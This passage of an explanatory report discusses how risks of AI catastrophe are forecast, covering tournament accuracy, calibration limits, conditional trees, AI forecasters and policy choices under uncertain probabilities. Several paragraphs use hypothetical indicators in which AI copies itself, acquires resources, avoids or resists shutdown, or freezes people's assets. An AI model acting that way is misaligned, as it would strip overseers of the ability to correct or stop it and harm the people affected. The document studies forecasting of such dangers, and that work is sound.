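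Forecasts of narrower risks also depend on AI capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median annual risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. For AIRO, each model predicted the best score on the capability index six months ahead, then forecast the risk again assuming the score would be at the 75th percentile of the model's predicted range. Under this assumption, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

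A conditional forecast doesn't measure how much risk faster progress would cause. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, and forecasters may have included those dangers in their answers. Slowing AI down without changing competition or regulation might therefore reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

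## Whether AI risk estimates can be calibrated, and what they can be used for

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. The chance of this is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the true probability of each event is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. The result therefore favours the lower probability by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 such forecasts, with none of the events happening.

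Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a record of past outcomes. Survival until 2100 would favour a risk estimate of 0.01% over one of 1% by a factor of only about 1.01. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect ways to judge them.

### Why overestimates of rare events go unnoticed

A forecaster can exaggerate rare dangers over a very large number of forecasts without getting a noticeably worse score. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on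 the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. Under the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion.

These numbers are large partly because the two people forecast different events, and luck then outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough under either score. But the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions.

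The logarithmic score penalizes the opposite mistake severely. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later forecast can offset. A forecaster who is unsure of a small probability should state the mean of their own distribution, which is the best answer under such a score and the right figure for calculating expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in inferring that the forecaster should state the high end of the plausible range, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the mean is best.

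Superforecasters earned their reputation on much more probable events. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, says that the tournaments run for US intelligence agencies used questions about events that experts thought 10 to 90% likely. The organisers left out questions such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day, because almost everyone would have got them right. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25 to 70% lower than those of its rivals and comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of forecasting training to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but nobody knows how quickly.

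People also handle tiny probabilities inconsistently. They usually treat a very small chance as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), which sets out FRI's plans after the tournament. FRI proposed testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities.

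### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

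Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have made it more accurate than the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would also forecast no extinction, and nobody would be alive to observe an error in that forecast.

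Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
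| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

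An earlier experiment found the same weakness in forecasts of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. The researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

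The results are good evidence that the tournament's AI experts understood the pace of AI progress better than its superforecasters did. If the four outcomes in the table were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in AI models helped cause all four, so the ratio for a single question, between 2 and 4 to 1, is probably closer to the truth.

It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the two groups also disagreed about what very capable AI would do. A superforecaster who was surprised by the test scores should raise their estimate of the risk, but doesn't need to adopt the experts' 3%. FRI also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risks, so nobody can dismiss either the high or the low estimates as the work of bad forecasters. The lack of a significant correlation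 doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because with at most 169 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would not have reached significance, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

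### Updating on an early sign

Forecasters who can't wait for the outcome can say in advance which earlier events would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on FRI's discussions between sceptics and people concerned about AI, give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if so she would raise her estimate to 28%. These numbers fix her estimate if the sign doesn't appear, because her two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 20%:

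0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result. On Alice's numbers, the sign has a 49% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 31.5% chance if not, a likelihood ratio of 1.56. Her odds of catastrophe would move from 1:4 to about 1:2.6, a probability of 28%. The discovery would raise her estimate by only eight percentage points because she thinks AI could well show this behaviour even if no catastrophe is coming.

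A similar sign that the participants considered in 2023 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a comparable group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% with that finding and 0.10% without it. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and put the risk at 25% with the finding and about 23% without it. The finding would reduce the ratio between the concerned group's estimate and the sceptics' from more than 200 to 25, but the two would still be 24 percentage points apart.

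Sceptics can't expect to change their minds much without contradicting their own estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk is already 0.1%. The two groups also expected the danger at very different times. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. They would not learn much from an uneventful 2030 about a danger that one side expects centuries later.

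An indicator can't help settle a disagreement if both sides expect the same result, as they did on many of the tournament's short-range questions. In the later study, some popular indicators would not have changed either group's median estimate. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a minor incident that technically counts.

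### Choosing better questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* to find more informative signs. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named intermediate events that would change that estimate. These answers form a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the probability of what follows.

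The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions and asked eight skilled forecasters how likely each event was and how they would update their estimates once they knew the answer. They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question scores low if the event is almost impossible, however dramatic, or if it is likely but would not change anyone's estimate.

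Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. One of the better ones was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Knowing the answer would resolve about 3.6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, would resolve 6.3%, but its answer is not due until 2050.

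The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%, and one about human–machine intelligence parity scored 0.14%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of a parity question on the forecasting site Metaculus. They agree with its 96% forecast for 2040, but they think the answer means little for policy because the question defines parity by performance in graduate exams. They favour forecasts of AI's effects on real work, which are harder to define but more useful.

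The comparison is based on only eight people, who spent at most a minute on each forecast. It also measures how they expect to update, and they may react differently when the events happen. The method is still a sensible way to spend less time on questions whose answers won't matter.

### Scores and checks without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions in the case of AI. There is little evidence to find through extra effort, and the medians from 2022 are now public, so participants in a new tournament could start from them. Their answers might then converge without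 becoming more accurate.

Researchers can also check whether a forecaster's numbers are coherent. Extinction can't be more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, and conditional estimates must average out to the overall one. Such errors are easy to make. A product manager at Metaculus, defending the use of probabilities, imagined someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, but would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers conflict, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate. Finding the conflict would make that person reconsider, but checking coherence alone can't show whether a careful sceptic at 0.1% or an equally careful pessimist at 20% is closer to the truth.

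Forecasts of smaller harms can eventually be scored. FRI's AIRO dashboard includes forecasts of cumulative harm from epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI at several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If an AI-caused disaster of that size came much sooner than the forecasts implied, that would be a reason to distrust the same forecasters' figures for larger disasters. A good record on smaller harms would be less reassuring if the largest catastrophes come about differently from smaller ones, as some nuclear accidents seem to.

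### Whether AI forecasters inherit the problem

In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters on that test. ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that several earlier claims of parity relied on questions whose outcomes were already known, and that such tests could leak information about the outcomes.

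Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment supplied the tournament's superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but a new comparison would be fairer, though the result would hardly matter for estimates of catastrophe.

ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Superforecasters have not shown that they can forecast catastrophes, so matching them on these questions does not establish that a model can. AIRO's four models gave widely different probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and we can't tell which is right from their scores on questions about share prices.

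AI forecasters could still help with part of the problem. Researchers could ask a model about 100,000 unlikely but ordinary events, such as a currency losing a tenth of its value in a week, which is far more than a person could forecast. If the model gave each event a probability of 0.1% and was well calibrated, about 100 of them would happen. This would test the model's calibration on ordinary events, but researchers would still have to judge whether it was as well calibrated for an event unlike anything in the record.

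### The case against using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor believe a government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them. In their view, people should ask for the evidence behind a probability of extinction from AI, just as they would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a doubter of such a probability, and think all three fail for AI.

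An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Rosenberg and colleagues found a disagreement over reference classes between two groups. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival.

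The Metaculus product manager replied that many serious risks, including escalation to nuclear war, lack a clear reference class, but that forecasts of them can still be useful. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another, while the site's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February. This shows that a group can make good use of scattered evidence. But invasions have many precedents, and this forecast could be checked within weeks, so the example supports forecasting wars more than it supports forecasting extinction.

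A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the physics is well understood. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is weakly supported and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI. Even a good theory could be wrong, and forecasters can't use the theory itself to calculate the chance that it is.

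Defenders of the estimates can accept most of this. Carlsmith's premises and the newer risk models are more useful for identifying which step people disagree about than for calculating a total. But if relying partly on judgement made an estimate unusable, governments would also have had to ignore the safety reports on particle colliders, since the chance that those reports were wrong was a matter of judgement.

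That leaves the forecaster's own opinion, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters put it close to zero. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upward, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

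Words have the same weakness and are less precise. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others, which found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when forecasters had to use phrases or a few broad categories instead of numbers. Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Those forecasts could be checked against outcomes, so the finding may not extend to forecasts of extinction, but it counts against the idea that rounding a forecast to "unlikely" makes it more honest. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people misread numbers too. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a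 thousand times too high for the label.

Estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is high can't show that it is low either. A reader of the essay made this objection, noting that Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which requires some view of the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, so they examined only the reasons why forecasts might be too high.

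Requiring proof of danger before restricting a technology is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. Other safety rules often require proof of safety instead. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its aeroplane is safe before it carries passengers. Which rule should apply to AI is a question about fairness and liberty, and a better forecast would not answer it.

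Tetlock and colleagues raise a related problem with relying on precaution rather than probabilities. If nobody may judge how plausible a danger is, anyone with a frightening enough story can block any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. People who reject such stories are judging their probability, even if they never write down a number.

### What a forecast is for

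Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people hope to achieve by exchanging estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Harford, an economist and columnist, notes that forecasts often serve to make conversation, attract attention or build a reputation. A forecast can also protect the forecaster, as in a story about Louis XI of France, who is said to have planned to execute his astrologer and mockingly asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by replying that he would die three days before the king.

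An accurate forecast can still leave out the important question. Harford recounts how planners at a large mainframe maker carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company could have made the wrong machines. Likewise, a government could know that the risk from AI was exactly 5% and still not know whether to spend money on computer security, biological defences or the ability to shut systems down.

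This is a strong objection to a single overall estimate, but conditional trees partly address it because they connect the estimate to events that a government can watch for or try to prevent. Governments also need some idea of how likely each danger is to set priorities among them. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a measured record of accuracy.

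They also distinguish the accuracy of a forecast from the decision about when to raise the alarm. In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches half of the real threats also raises false alarms in 31% of harmless cases, while a superforecaster who catches half does so in only 16%. But to catch 99% of the threats, the superforecaster must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases, compared with 96% for the ordinary forecaster. Better forecasting therefore helps much less when a government is determined to miss almost no threats, as many people think it should be when the threat is extinction.

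### Deciding with a range

An assessor who can't defend a single probability may be able to defend a range, such as 0.1% to 10%. If they can also weight each value in the range by how likely it is, they can use the weighted average as a single probability for a one-off decision, because expected loss depends only on that average. An imprecise probability is a range without such weights. It suits an assessor who thinks the evidence rules out values outside the range but gives no good reason to favour one value inside it.

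Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a government is considering two measures. Compulsory incident reports and shutdown drills would cost $1 billion and cut the risk by a tenth. A long pause in AI development would cost $2 trillion in lost benefits and cut the risk by half.

| Measure | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Net benefit if the risk is 10% | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
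| Reports and drills | $9 billion | $999 billion | 0.01% |
| Long pause | −$1.95 trillion | $3 trillion | 4% |

The reports and drills are worth their cost at every risk estimate in the range, so the government can adopt them without settling the argument about the risk. A sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study similarly wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is true of the reports and drills, which are cheap, but not of the pause, which is worth its cost at 25% but not at 1%.

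To decide on the pause, the government needs either better evidence or a further rule. It could choose the option with the smaller expected loss at the highest risk in the range. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is $7 trillion with the pause, including its cost, and $10 trillion without it, so this rule favours the pause. Or the government could minimise its largest possible regret, which is $1.95 trillion if it pauses and $3 trillion if it doesn't. This rule also favours the pause. If the top of the range were 7%, however, the largest regret from not pausing would fall to $1.5 trillion, and the second rule would favour not pausing while the first would still favour the pause. The upper limit of the range can therefore affect the decision as much as a single estimate would, and it needs to be justified just as carefully.

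Averaging the estimates into a single number doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the decision then depends on which estimates the government includes. If it gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10%, the mean is about 5% and it should pause. Including a third estimate of 1%, again with equal weights, lowers the mean to 3.7%, and the government should not pause.

An early sign can provide better evidence. A government that puts the risk at 3% would reject the pause today. If it then saw the sign Alice was watching for, and gave it the same likelihood ratio of 1.56, its estimate would rise to 4.6% and the pause would become worthwhile. The government could prepare for a pause now, which would cost much less than pausing, and commit to one only if the sign appeared.

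All these results depend on the $100 trillion figure. Some people count the loss of every future generation and treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. Any probability above zero then justifies any cost, so there is no point in estimating the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

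They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their essay added that the policies should help if the risk is high. The reports and drills meet both conditions if they also prevent ordinary accidents, but if they prevent only the catastrophe, they waste money at any risk below 1 in 10,000.

The table also assumes that a pause would reduce the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase it, a higher estimate of the risk would be a stronger reason not to pause. To settle whether a pause would help, a government needs forecasts of the risk under each policy, which Morris recommends and FRI has begun to collect from AI models. The questions need careful wording. A forecaster who is asked for the risk if the United States passes strict AI rules may give a high figure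 because only alarming events would have persuaded Congress to pass them, even if the rules would make people safer.
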